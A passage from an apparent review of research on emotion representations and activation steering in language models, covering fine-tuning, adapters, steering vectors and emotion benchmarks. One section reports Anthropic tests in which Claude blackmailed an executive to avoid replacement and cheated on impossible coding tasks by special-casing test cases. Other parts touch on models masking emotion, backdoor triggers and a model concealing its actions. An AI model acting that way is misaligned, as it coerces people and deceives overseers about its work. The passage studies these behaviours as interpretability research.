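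Hollowell also compared base models with the versions Google had trained as assistants. The main axis of variation among the emotion vectors matched human ratings of pleasantness about equally well before and after this training. For the 27-billion-parameter models, the correlation rose from 0.72 to 0.77, a smaller change than the minimum Hollowell had set in advance as meaningful. The overall arrangement of emotions therefore survives much heavier training than 280 pairs. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly an emotion representation becomes active, and that researchers who study only the arrangement could miss a large change in expressed distress.

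Soligo and colleagues are cautious about their own result because, like Anthropic, they worry about masking. They are especially concerned about more capable models, which might act on hidden anger at a user in ways that are hard to predict. They are also particularly wary of training that targets a model's written reasoning, because it could remove a useful warning sign. They think Gemma probably can't manage its output strategically enough to mask emotion, because its breakdowns are incoherent, but that argument wouldn't apply to a model that stays composed under pressure.

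Masking is hard to detect because there is no ground truth for hidden emotions. Researchers could partly test whether the word scores detect it by deliberately training a model to write calmly while still showing the effects of rejection on a separate measure, such as its choice of actions. If the scores failed to distinguish that model from the DPO model, they would be no use for detecting masking. Until then, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that DPO lowered the scores for negative emotion words in Gemma's middle layers, even on text that was already distressed.

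### When does the change appear?

Writing out the matrix product shows how an adapter's contribution depends on its input. Let a₁ to a₆₄ be the rows of A and b₁ to b₆₄ the columns of B. The adapter's contribution is then

sBAx = s[(a₁ · x)b₁ + (a₂ · x)b₂ + … + (a₆₄ · x)b₆₄]

Each row of A measures one property of the input, and the adapter adds the direction in the matching column of B, scaled by that measurement.

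Suppose a rank-1 adapter has s = 1, a₁ = (1, 0) and b₁ = (0, −2), and the first number in x is high after a rejection. When x is (3, 1) after a rejection, the adapter adds (0, −6). When a user asks for a recipe and x is (0, 1), it adds nothing. A constant vector of (0, −6) would add (0, −6) in both cases.

Whether training produces such a selective adapter depends on the data. Of the 280 DPO pairs for Gemma, 277 came from the second or third turn of a conversation, after at least one rejection, and all of them involved number puzzles. Training on these pairs therefore doesn't penalise an adapter for also affecting responses to unrelated prompts, such as requests for recipes. An adapter that always pushed the model towards calm could lower the DPO loss just as well as one that did so only after a rejection.

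Wang and colleagues found that adapters often learn to add something close to a constant vector. They took single-layer adapters trained on their tasks and recorded what each one added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these additions lay along the same line, though they could still have differed in size, and some could have pointed the opposite way because the researchers ignored the sign of the similarity. Adding the common direction as a fixed steering vector reproduced part of the trained behaviour.

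*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) applied the same kind of analysis to models trained to write insecure code or to steer a user into saying a particular word. These tasks don't concern affect, but the finding suggests one reason training on puzzles could calm Gemma's replies about other subjects. If the model already has a general representation of calm, and training finds a direction that strengthens it, the effect should spread well beyond puzzles.

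A constant vector can also produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe ones when it didn't. They got the same behaviour, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind, by adding a single vector at the last token of every prompt. Early evidence suggests that the vector changed the last token's attention queries so that they matched the trigger when it was present, which led the model to choose the risky option. When the researchers restored the original queries, the trigger stopped working.

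A constant vector adds the same thing every time, but its effect on the reply can still depend on context. The researchers trained this vector to have a context-dependent effect. When they tested whether the model could report that it had a trigger, accuracy was low with both the vector and the adapter. A vector made by subtracting averages has had no such training, so there is no reason to expect it to take effect only after a rejection.

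Adapters keep some advantage over steering vectors on harder tasks. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained steering vectors on mathematics problems and found that they produced most of the gains of full training. In most cases where the vectors fell short, an adapter matched full training.

For Gemma, a developer could run the original and DPO models on the same recipes, puzzles and rejections and compare how their activations differ on each. If the differences were similar in direction and size throughout, a single vector might reproduce most of the adapter's effect. If they appeared mainly after rejections, the adapter would be changing activations selectively, which an ordinary steering vector can't do.

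### Which other behaviours shift?

A constant push would also show up on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such traces in 33 models trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran random web text through each model before and after training and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. When they strengthened this difference in a model trained on the false baking facts, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about a method for baking cakes.

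An AI agent then received these differences without knowing what the training had been for. With five chances to question each model, it identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the differences did so for 39%, even with 50 chances.

Minder and colleagues think overfitting causes these traces. When every example shares a subject, the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the trained model's activations along the trace with those of the original model. Predictions got worse on the training data in all three models they tested, and better on ordinary text in two of them. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces, and even one unrelated sample for every ten training samples made a clear difference. But it sometimes also weakened what the developers wanted the model to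 learn.

These results concern facts, advice and word games rather than affect, but they are a reason to check the Gemma recipe. Its DPO data included no unrelated examples. Both responses in each pair address the same puzzle, so the puzzle should mostly cancel out, as shared apologies do, leaving the difference in tone. The training therefore most likely pushes the model towards calm in general. That would be welcome in a customer service bot but could be a nuisance when a user wants an angry character in a story.

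A model with a problem like that could still score well on benchmarks, because the shift in tone might appear only in fiction, in condolences, or in how firmly the model disagrees with a user.

Researchers who study personality traits have a more direct way to find such shifts. They built steering vectors, called persona vectors, for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. They then fine-tuned models on various datasets and measured how far the activations moved along each vector. The movement correlated strongly with the change in the matching trait, whether or not the training was meant to change it. For example, models fine-tuned only on wrong answers to school mathematics problems became more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to invent facts.

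The vectors also helped predict the effect of a dataset before training. The researchers compared the activations for the dataset's responses with those for the model's own responses to the same prompts. If the dataset's activations lay further along the sycophancy vector, training on it tended to make the model more sycophantic. The method also worked on real chatbot conversations, even after the researchers removed the examples in which another model detected the trait.

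A developer could apply the same procedure to affect, using vectors for calm, joy and sadness before fine-tuning to flag training data that would change more than the intended emotion. Gemma's apologetic "calm" examples would be a good first test. After fine-tuning, a shift along the joy vector on neutral prompts would suggest that the model had become more cheerful overall, and a drop along the sadness vector when users describe a bereavement might mean that it had become worse at matching their mood. The published work included optimism among its additional traits but not distress, so a developer would first have to confirm that a shift along an emotion vector predicts the tone of the replies.

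## Where the effects of an activation edit land

Fine-tuning Gemma on number puzzles also calmed its answers to unrelated questions. The effects of an activation edit spread to later layers and later tokens, and they can change a model's decisions as well as its tone. The edit looks easier to contain than fine-tuning because the developer chooses the layer, the token and the vector, but only the addition itself is local.

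### How an edit spreads

Write h(l, t) for the residual stream at token t after layer l. Each layer adds an update U, which it computes from the current token and, through attention, from earlier ones:

h(l, t) = h(l − 1, t) + U_l(h(l − 1, 1), …, h(l − 1, t))

Suppose a developer adds αv after layer 20, at token 50 only. Layers 1 to 20 have already processed that token, so the edit can't affect them. Tokens 1 to 49 don't change either, because a token never reads from later ones. Layer 21 receives the altered vector, passes it on, and computes a different update from it:

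change in h(21, 50) = αv + ΔU₂₁

ΔU₂₁ is layer 21's update with the edit minus its update without it. Each later layer adds its own difference, so in a 62-layer model the total change at token 50 is αv + ΔU₂₁ + … + ΔU₆₂. The ΔU terms can strengthen the emotion, cancel part of it, or change something unrelated.

The αv term often still represents the same emotion in later layers. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* compared emotion directions across the layers of Llama-3.2-3B and found that their cosine similarity was typically above 0.90 in the deeper layers, so a joy vector added there still points roughly towards joy in the layers that follow.

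Token 51's activations are unchanged up to layer 20. At layer 21, its attention uses token 50's key, which helps determine how much attention token 50 gets, and token 50's value, which is the information passed on. If we ignore normalisation, the edit adds αW_K v to the key and αW_V v to the value, where W_K and W_V are the layer's key and value weight matrices.

For example, if token 51 gives 10% of its attention to token 50, and the edit changes token 50's value by (2, 0), the information token 51 receives changes by (0.2, 0). The altered key can also raise token 50's attention score. A rise of 1 would increase its share of attention from 10% to 23%, and token 51 would then receive more of everything token 50 represents, including parts unrelated to emotion. In Berg and Kaiser's experiment, edits changed later choices through the cached keys and values alone.

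Once the edit changes which word the model writes, that word becomes the next input, and all the layers process it, including layers 1 to 20. An edit after the last layer, like the one Yong and colleagues used, can affect later tokens only this way, because no layer is left to process the altered vector.

Many methods edit the activations at every new token, so each token receives its own edit as well as the effects of earlier ones. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* attributes "oversteering", in which small changes compound and damage the text, to this build-up. The paper's method edits the cache only once, and the edit can't compound at the edited token because the stored keys and values don't pass through any more layers. Later tokens still attend to those keys and values, which affect the activations in their layers.

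Anthropic observed the same kind of spread in Claude without any edit. In one test, a user said their marriage was going either "really hard" or "really good", then wrote identical sentences about an anniversary party. On the shared words, the "happy" reading was nearly the same for both versions in early layers but remained different in late ones. The difference was also pronounced at the last token before Claude's reply.

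Emotion readings at that token had a correlation of 0.87 with readings over the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The test covered only eight prompts, but it suggests that an edit at a single token could set the tone of a whole reply.

### An edit near the bottom of the model

Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, looked for the best place to add empathy to Llama-3.1-8B and settled on layers 2 and 3. Niranjan and colleagues settled on the same layers, but they are the same three researchers, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

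They again used attribution patching, on 64 short exchanges about empathy and negotiation that stopped just before a revealing word. For each activation, they estimated its contribution to the difference in score between a fitting word and an unfitting one:

contribution ≈ (activation in the fitting run − activation in the unfitting run) × gradient

The gradient is how quickly the difference in word scores changes as the activation changes. Each layer's score is the sum of the contributions of its 32 attention heads. For emotional support, layer 2 scored highest, at 3.84, which was 2.63 more than the next-highest layer. For emotional disclosure, in which the model talks about its own feelings, layer 3 scored highest, at 4.12. Nearly all of the effect came from the last 15 of the 50 tokens.

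Part of this result may reflect where the two prompts differed, rather than where the model works out an empathetic reply. The first 35 tokens were instructions. If both runs had the same instructions, the activations there were identical, and the formula had to give zero. Replacing early-layer activations at the remaining tokens is also close to replacing the words themselves. The best layers for calming Gemma with adapters were much later in the model, although those experiments changed weights and targeted distress.

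To build the vector for emotional support, the researchers averaged layer-2 activations over at least 11 supportive texts and subtracted the average for at least 11 dismissive ones. They wrote one text of each kind and had GPT-4 generate the rest. They then added the vector to the last 15 tokens and tried eight strengths on 100 text-message conversations:

| Strength | Affect score | Perplexity |
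|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 20 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 55 |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 90 |
| 4.0 | below 0.96 | 450 |

Raising the strength from 2.0 to 2.5 improved the affect score by 4.3% and increased perplexity by 64%. Perplexity rose about 0.9 points for each 0.01 gain in affect up to 2.0, and about 9 points for the same gain between 2.0 and 2.5. The researchers chose 2.0 and called the loss of fluency moderate, but perplexity had already tripled at that strength. Some of that rise may reflect a tone the model wouldn't normally use, so perplexity alone isn't enough to judge how much worse the writing became.

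The affect score also measures only positive sentiment. It is the probability that a text is positive, as estimated by a classifier trained on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The sweep therefore shows that the edit made the wording more positive, but not that the replies were more empathetic. A good reply to someone whose father has died might contain "sorry" and "awful" and score badly, while a cheerful reply could score well.

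The paper's examples include this kind of mismatch. In a casual exchange about who was going sledding, the edited model wrote, "You have grown up into such an amazing person." The wording is clearly positive, but human raters gave the reply 2 out of 5 for naturalness.

On average, raters gave the edited replies 3.50 out of 5 for emotional quality, compared with 2.38 for the unedited model's replies. But each condition had only 10 to 46 rated replies, and Chebrolu and colleagues report significant differences only against a prompt and an edit to all layers, not against the unedited model.

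They also argue that the effect builds up over several turns, but the share of positive replies rose from 0.33 in their baseline to about 0.78 whether they edited both of the model's turns or neither, so the edit can't be the cause. Replies scored highest for naturalness, at 3.88, when they edited only the first turn. None of the differences between these multi-turn conditions was statistically significant, though the derivation gives a reason to expect some carry-over, since the model goes on reading the reply it wrote under the edit.

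### Editing individual neurons and attention heads

A vector added to the residual stream is available to everything in the next layer. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* describes an attempt at a more selective edit, which changes only the neurons and attention heads that contribute most to an emotion.

For neurons, they could calculate each contribution directly. A feed-forward block's update is a sum:

update = g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + g₃w₃ + …

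Each g is a neuron's activation, and each w is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by g. The neuron's contribution to an emotion direction v is therefore g(w · v). If a neuron has an activation of 3 and its vector has a component of 0.2 along the anger direction, it contributes 0.6 in that direction.

They ranked attention heads by experiment instead, setting one head's output to zero, recomputing the activation, and measuring how far it had moved back along the emotion direction. The heads whose removal caused the largest drops ranked highest.

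Only a few components in each layer seemed to matter. Switching off the top two to four neurons per layer sharply reduced the emotion reading, and switching off as many as 128 reduced it only a little more. Switching off randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. This is limited evidence, because the researchers had ranked the neurons by their contribution to the same direction they then measured, so removing the top ones was bound to lower the reading. Their test on generated text doesn't have this problem.

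For that test, they assembled a circuit of 560 components for each emotion, an average of ten for each of the model's 56 attention and feed-forward blocks. They gave every block a minimum number and assigned the rest to blocks where a small change moved the final activation furthest towards the emotion. They then shifted these components at the last token of the prompt by the average difference between that emotion and all six emotions they studied.

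The test used 480 everyday events that hadn't been used to find the circuits, with six emotions for each. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the style of each reply matched the target emotion:

| Method | Successful replies |
|---|---|
| Prompt naming the emotion | 98.96% |
| Vectors added at layers 11 to 20 | 91.22% |
| Circuit edit | 99.65% |

Nearly two-thirds of the gap between the vectors and the circuit edit comes from surprise, which the vectors produced 67.71% of the time and the circuit edit 100% of the time. The circuit edit succeeded in about 20 more replies out of 2,880 than the prompt did, a difference too small to matter much in practice.

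The circuit edit is more selective within each block, but it changes components in all 28 layers, while the vectors were added to ten. Its advantage could come from choosing the right components, from covering more layers, or from a better strength. Adding vectors to all 28 layers would have been a useful comparison. The yes-or-no judgement also doesn't measure how strong the emotion was or how well the model wrote, and the replies were only a sentence or two long.

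Editing only selected components doesn't fully separate the emotions either. Circuits for different emotions had an average neuron overlap of about 6%, but their attention heads overlapped by about 45%. Changing the heads used for fear could therefore also affect sadness or anger.

The residual-stream vectors worked much less evenly on Qwen2.5-7B than on Llama. They produced happiness and surprise more than 92% of the time, but anger, sadness, fear and disgust less than 5% of the time. Prompts produced each of the six emotions at least 84% of the time, so Qwen can write in those tones. The researchers suggest that safety training makes the vectors for negative emotions less effective on Qwen. The problem may instead be that the layers and strength that suited Llama didn't suit Qwen.

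### From tone to decisions

The experiments so far measure only how a model writes. Anthropic also tested what Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses and does, using the emotion vectors it had made from Claude's short stories. As a basic check, the researchers converted each vector into scores for possible next words. The "desperate" vector gave high scores to words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector to "grief" and "tears".

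The 64 activities in Anthropic's preference experiment ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. Before any edit, activities with higher "blissful" readings tended to have higher chess-style ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those with higher "hostile" readings tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

Adding the vectors then shifted the ratings, which work like chess ratings. "Blissful" raised them by 212 points, so an activity that had won half of its comparisons would win 77%. "Hostile" lowered them by 303 points, which would reduce that half to about 15%. Across 35 vectors, those whose readings correlated more positively with the ratings also tended to raise the ratings more when added, with a correlation of 0.85.

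Claude only had to pick A or B, so these choices contain almost no emotional language for a tone classifier to detect. The experiment is limited because the edit changed how Claude represented the activity's description. An activity may have lost because the edit made it seem hostile, without any change in Claude's general preferences.

The blackmail test is closer to a real decision. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. The released model rarely does this.

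Anthropic reports that adding the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate and adding "calm" lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced some extreme replies, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

Other vectors had less predictable effects. Adding a moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but adding a large amount led Claude to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail. A developer might reduce nervousness to make an assistant sound more confident, without expecting it to become more willing to threaten someone.

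In one of Anthropic's impossible programming tasks, Claude had to add up a list of numbers within a time limit that no legitimate solution could meet. Its first solution was correct but too slow. Claude then noticed a pattern in the test cases and wrote a shortcut that passed them without solving the general problem. The "desperate" reading rose after each failure, spiked when Claude considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

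Adding "calm" reduced this kind of cheating. Subtracting "calm" increased it about as much as adding "desperate" did, and adding "desperate" sometimes produced text with no emotional wording.

### Why a check of tone can miss this

An edit can change a model's conduct with little change in its wording. Suppose a model is equally likely to cheat or to admit failure, and has about a 1 in 400 chance of writing an outburst. If an edit adds 2 to the score for cheating and to the score for an outburst, we can calculate the new chances with the function σ from earlier. The chance of cheating rises from 50% to 88%, while the chance of an outburst rises from 0.25% to 1.8%, so more than 98% of replies would still read calmly.

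The real effects on these scores are unknown. But the example shows that an edit can produce calm cheating without favouring cheating over emotional language, as long as the choice between cheating and not cheating was already close.

A strong enough edit may change a model's decisions regardless of which emotion it represents. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* added emotion vectors to small models while they made choices in situations based on economic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma. When Llama-3.2-3B reasoned before answering, emotion vectors moved its choices by an average of 28.3% of the available range, compared with 29.1% for random vectors.

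Emotion vectors moved Llama's choices by a net 6.7% of the range in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 0.4% for random vectors. For Gemma-3-4B, the net shift was about zero with both kinds of vector. Researchers who steer with an emotion and see a decision change therefore need to test a random vector of the same strength before attributing the change to the emotion.

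Anthropic's results are harder to explain as random disruption to the model, because the effects depended on whether "calm" was added or subtracted. Adding it reduced blackmail, and subtracting it produced more extreme responses. In the programming tests, adding and subtracting it moved the cheating rate in opposite directions.

In the games, the edits changed the choices of 18 of 23 models more when the models reasoned in writing first. This fits the derivation, since each altered word becomes input for the next, but the study didn't isolate that cause. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to detect affected decisions from the words in the reasoning, and asked the model to reconsider any decision the classifier flagged. In the five models they tested, this reduced the average shift by only 4% to 9%.

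### What does a "desperate" vector represent?

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) questions whether emotion explains Anthropic's results. Stories about desperate people are usually also about people with few options left. A vector made from these stories could represent that situation, and adding it could make the model act as characters in it tend to act. Peiris argues that the vector would then only partly represent whatever drives the behaviour.

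According to Peiris, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, reports that positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more common and negative ones made them less common. A vector for a perfectionist personality also reduced them, although perfectionism isn't an emotion. Peiris suggests that paranoia and perfectionism both put the model in a situation that calls for care.

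If those results hold up, positive or calm states do not always make a model safer. Desperation encouraged cheating on impossible tasks, but fear or suspicion might stop a model from deleting files. An edit that makes an assistant more cheerful could remove some of that caution.

Peiris argues, less convincingly, that if desperation caused the cheating, strengthening it should have made Claude visibly desperate. As the arithmetic above shows, an edit can change a close decision without making an outburst likely. Peiris also writes that the desperation edit changed Claude's tone but not its behaviour, which doesn't match Anthropic's report that cheating increased while the text sometimes stayed calm.

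Peiris proposes a better test, which is to measure both the emotion vectors and the sparse autoencoder features in episodes where Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. If features for concealment were active while the emotion readings did not change, emotion vectors would be missing something important about the model's conduct. The system card reports only the autoencoder features for those episodes.

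A developer who adds the vector to edit tone also changes what the model does, whether the vector represents desperation or a lack of options.

Anthropic suggests watching for spikes in desperation or panic as an early warning of bad behaviour. This is harder on a model that someone is already steering. Suppose d and c are the "desperate" and "calm" vectors, both of length 1. The desperation reading is d · h, and adding αc changes it to

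d · (h + αc) = d · h + α(d · c)

If the cosine similarity between the two vectors is −0.4 and α is 2, the reading falls by 0.8 before later layers process the edit. A developer could correct for this at the edited layer by adding 0.8 back. In later layers, the reading also includes the effects of that processing, so a fixed correction no longer works. It is safer to give the edited and unedited models the same tasks, including some they can't complete honestly, and compare what they do.

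## How finely strength and target can be set

A vector that adds calm can also change what a model does, so developers need to know how precisely they can control each method's effects. Suppose a tutoring company wants its chatbot to sound slightly more cheerful. A small adjustment should make the chatbot a little more cheerful without adding surprise or agitation, and the chatbot must still explain fractions correctly. The company also needs to be able to turn the cheerfulness off for a student who has just mentioned a death in the family. A method can meet some of these requirements but not others, so each needs its own test.

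### Prompts, vectors and training compared

PsySET, the benchmark by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, compares the methods by steering four models towards the same emotions, such as joy, anger, guilt and pride. Two of the models are from Meta's Llama family, and the other two are smaller models from Google and Alibaba.

The six tasks come from psychology, where experimenters put people in a mood and then look for its effects. The model picks its current emotion from a list and describes its feelings in its own words. It completes word fragments and recalls words from a list of pleasant and unpleasant ones. It also invents a personal memory and continues an ambiguous story, and a sad person would tend to make both of these sad.

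Open-ended accuracy is the share of longer answers that GPT-4o matched to the target emotion, and self-report accuracy is the share of correct picks from the list. GPT-4o also rated fluency from 1 to 5, and gave the unsteered model 5.0. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Open-ended accuracy | Self-report accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
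| Mean-difference vector, layers 16 and 17 | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Strong probe vector, all layers | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 |

The few-shot prompt, which includes example statements from someone feeling the emotion, did best overall. Its perfect self-report score means little, because the prompt names the emotion and the model can repeat it. But prompts with examples or descriptions also came closest to the target on the word tasks, where repeating the name helps less.

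The strong edit to all layers had the highest open-ended accuracy, but the researchers treat it as a failure because its average fluency fell below their minimum of 4. At a lower strength, the same vector kept fluency at 4.5, and Llama usually wrote in the intended emotion (72.7% open-ended accuracy) but picked it from the list only 1.7% of the time. Editing only two middle layers avoided most of this mismatch.

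For vectors, the source text mattered more than how the researchers calculated the direction. Mean-difference and probe vectors made from Reddit comments scored almost the same, 74.6% and 74.5%. Vectors made from the researchers' own synthetic sentences did worse, even though the sentences contained less noise. Real comments vary more in subject and style, which may help unwanted features average out. Developers who generate their own examples may therefore get better vectors by varying the wording as well as the topics.

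The table can't show whether SFT is a better training objective than DPO. The SFT model trained for 2,048 steps on neutral sentences that the researchers had paired with emotional versions. The DPO model trained for 128 steps on social media posts labelled by emotion. An angry post and a joyful post usually describe different events, so DPO may have learned from differences unrelated to tone. By contrast, both responses in each pair that calmed Gemma came from Gemma and concerned the same puzzle.

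The SFT row may also understate how well SFT can work. According to an appendix, the most effective dataset for SFT was a different one, made up of first-person emotional statements.

### How smoothly does the emotion increase?

The researchers set the strength of a prompt with adverbs such as "slightly" and "intensely". Moving the few-shot prompt from medium to high intensity raised open-ended accuracy only from 84.6% to 87.3%. For a probe vector at layers 16 and 17, raising the injection strength from 3 to 5 increased accuracy from 50.3% to 74.5% but lowered fluency from 4.8 to 4.3.

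Accuracy may not reflect differences in intensity, so the study's human raters also compared pairs of texts generated with the same method at different settings. With vectors, they found stronger emotion at each higher setting, a more reliable pattern than with the other methods.

The usable range of strengths was narrow and depended on the number of edited layers. Strengths of about 1 to 8 worked for a small group of layers. For all layers, the range was 0.2 to 0.8, and even these values damaged the text. SFT increased emotion fairly smoothly with more training steps and kept quality high, while DPO's effect changed unpredictably.

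*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* gives a better idea of what readers notice, because its 190 raters had no part in the research. They gave more than 7,000 ratings to texts from a version of Llama 3 with its safety restrictions removed. The researchers added emotion vectors at every layer, using eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each rater read texts written from one of 19 prompts and rated each of six emotions from 0 to 7.

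| Target emotion | Average rating without an edit | Average rating at strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Disgust and fear responded strongly, while surprise barely changed. A shortage of examples doesn't explain the difference, since surprise had 5,839 texts and fear only 814. Joy reached 4.63 at a strength of 0.30, then fell with the last increase.

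The paper's abstract supports its claim about disgust and fear with effect sizes of 0.616 and 0.540, on a scale from 0 to 1. These measure how much the ratings depended on which emotion the researchers targeted. The corresponding figures for strength are 0.291 and 0.113, but they average over texts aimed at all six emotions, so they understate how well the control works on the targeted emotion. The average ratings are a clearer guide.

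The text stayed comprehensible up to a strength of about 0.15 and became less so beyond that, so less than half of the tested range could be used without making the text harder to understand. Small steps within that range may also be hard for one person to notice. For the five emotions that responded, agreement between individual raters was only 0.24 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect. Averages over ten raters were much more consistent, at 0.71 to 0.87. A product team that averages ratings could therefore measure a small change in tone that many of its users would miss.

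Yong and colleagues tested graded intensity with an edit after the last layer. They used three strengths, eight emotions and three models, and had GPT-4o score the target emotion from 0 to 100. For Qwen2.5-7B, they also measured how similar the edited replies were in meaning to unedited ones:

| Strength | Average emotion score | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.5 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 0.92 |
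| 10 | 76.2 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 84.2 | 0.80 |

Each unit of strength added about 0.74 points to the emotion score between strengths 5 and 10, but only 0.2 between 10 and 50. No layers follow this position, so apart from the final normalisation, the edit changes a given word's score by the same amount at every step, whatever the sentence is about. Normalisation limits how fast that change grows with α, because it divides the edited activation by its typical size, which also grows with α. This could explain part of the slowdown, although emotion scores also have less room to rise as they approach 100.

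The similarity figures probably overstate the damage. The score of 1.00 appears to come from comparing an unedited reply with itself. The models sampled words partly at random, so two unedited replies to the same message would also differ. Comparing two unedited replies would have shown how much of the drop to 0.92 came from the edit.

Yong and colleagues describe the relationship between strength and emotion as monotonic, meaning that each increase in strength raises the score. This is true of the averages but not of every emotion, so a control that works well on average can fail for the one a developer needs. As strength increased, Llama's disgust score rose from 51.3 to 61.6, fell to 54.2, then rose to 63.1. The 70-billion-parameter Qwen model's trust score stayed between 76.9 and 78.1 throughout.

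In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered how positive or negative summaries sounded. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, prompts moved the average sentiment score from −0.08 down to −0.30 or up to 0.27. Steering vectors covered a wider range, from −0.55 at a strength of −2 to 0.79 at a strength of 2. Quality dropped sharply beyond 2 in either direction. Prompts matched vectors on larger models, so the vectors' wider range may not hold there.

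*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and famous people. None was an emotion, though neuroticism comes close. As steering strength increased, the target behaviour usually became more pronounced, peaked, and then weakened. Vectors built from more examples could be used at higher strengths, at least for the vegan character used to illustrate this.

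The distance between the two sets of examples did not predict which behaviours would respond; its correlation with the steering results was −0.045. So a developer can't estimate the right strength from the vector's length.

### Could developers scale a trained adapter?

PsySET used the number of training steps to control the intensity of fine-tuning. In one comparison, raters read text from SFT models trained for 128, 512 and 2,048 steps. Each level needs its own saved adapter, so the developer must choose the levels in advance. With injection, strength is a single number that the operator can change before each new token.

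Multiplying a finished adapter by a number might give similar control:

W → W + γsBA

Setting γ to 0 gives the original model, setting it to 1 gives the trained version, and 0.5 should give something in between. If the software keeps the adapter separate from the weights, the operator can choose γ for each conversation without retraining.

For a given input to one matrix, doubling γ doubles what the adapter adds. The effect on the whole model won't necessarily double, because each layer receives activations that earlier adapters have already changed. Suppose adapters in 62 layers each strengthened a calm signal by 1% when γ = 1. The combined increase would be 85%, compared with 36% at γ = 0.5 and 241% at γ = 2. Real adapters don't all multiply one signal, but the example shows why halving γ need not halve the effect, and why values above 1 are risky.

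The earlier finding that some adapters add nearly the same direction to every token suggests that γ could sometimes work much like an injection strength. PsySET didn't test this, so the argument relies on the formulas rather than on measurements of tone. A developer could run a small test by generating replies at several values of γ and having people or a judge model rate their emotion and fluency.

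### Hitting one emotion without the others

Raters in the style-vector study often noticed other emotions besides the intended one. Texts steered towards anger also seemed more disgusted and sadder, and slightly more fearful. Steering towards disgust raised anger, and steering towards fear raised sadness. Some overlap is natural, since an angry complaint about a filthy hotel room will probably express disgust too. But a developer who wants a firm tone may not want contempt as well.

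The automatic classifier made the vectors look more selective because its emotion probabilities have to add up to 1, so when one rises, the others must fall in total. The human raters used six separate scales and could rate a text high for both anger and disgust. PsySET's open-ended accuracy could miss the same overlap, because it counts only whether the label matches the target. Even with the classifier, increasing the strength of the anger vector raised the anger score from about 0.05 to only 0.2, while the disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5.

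Overlap between two traits can also be mainly one-way. When Braun and colleagues steered a Qwen model towards toxic language, its summaries became more negative, but steering towards negative sentiment did not make them noticeably more toxic. The angle between two vectors is the same whichever one is applied, so it can't explain this difference alone. The researchers attribute it to toxic text usually being negative, while negative text often isn't toxic. Developers therefore have to measure each vector's side effects separately.

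Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, looked for the cause of such overlap in the steering vectors. Kuli steered Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time, towards four emotions. Only sadness reached the level found in real recordings. When the target was anger, a classifier gave happiness a probability of 0.33 and anger 0.18. When the target was surprise, happiness got 0.46 and surprise 0.14.

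Kuli built each vector twice, using recordings from different speakers. The two anger vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with each other and 0.60 with surprise, so they were almost as close to another emotion as to a second measurement of anger. Sadness was much more distinct. A probe could still tell anger, happiness and surprise apart 68% of the time at one layer, compared with 33% by chance, so Moshi's activations contained information that subtracting averages didn't isolate.

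An obvious remedy is to remove the direction the emotions share. If s is that direction, with length 1, and β is the fraction to keep, the new vector is

v − (1 − β)(v · s)s

For example, let the shared direction s be (1, 0) and the anger vector be (0.8, 0.6). Halving the shared part gives (0.4, 0.6), which becomes (0.55, 0.83) after rescaling to length 1. More of the edit now goes into the part specific to anger, which rises from 0.6 to 0.83.

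On Moshi, keeping half of the shared part raised the anger probability from 0.18 to 0.29 and cut happiness from 0.33 to 0.16. Removing all of it reduced anger to 0.02, so anger seems to depend on some of it. For surprise, removing even half made the result worse.

These results concern sound, where happiness, anger and surprise may share features such as energy or pitch, so they don't show that text vectors overlap similarly. But the same test would work on text. A developer could build each emotion vector from two separate sets of topics and check that the two versions resemble each other much more than they resemble the vectors for other emotions. This check requires no generated replies and could reveal a poor vector early.

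### What joy and anger do to other behaviour

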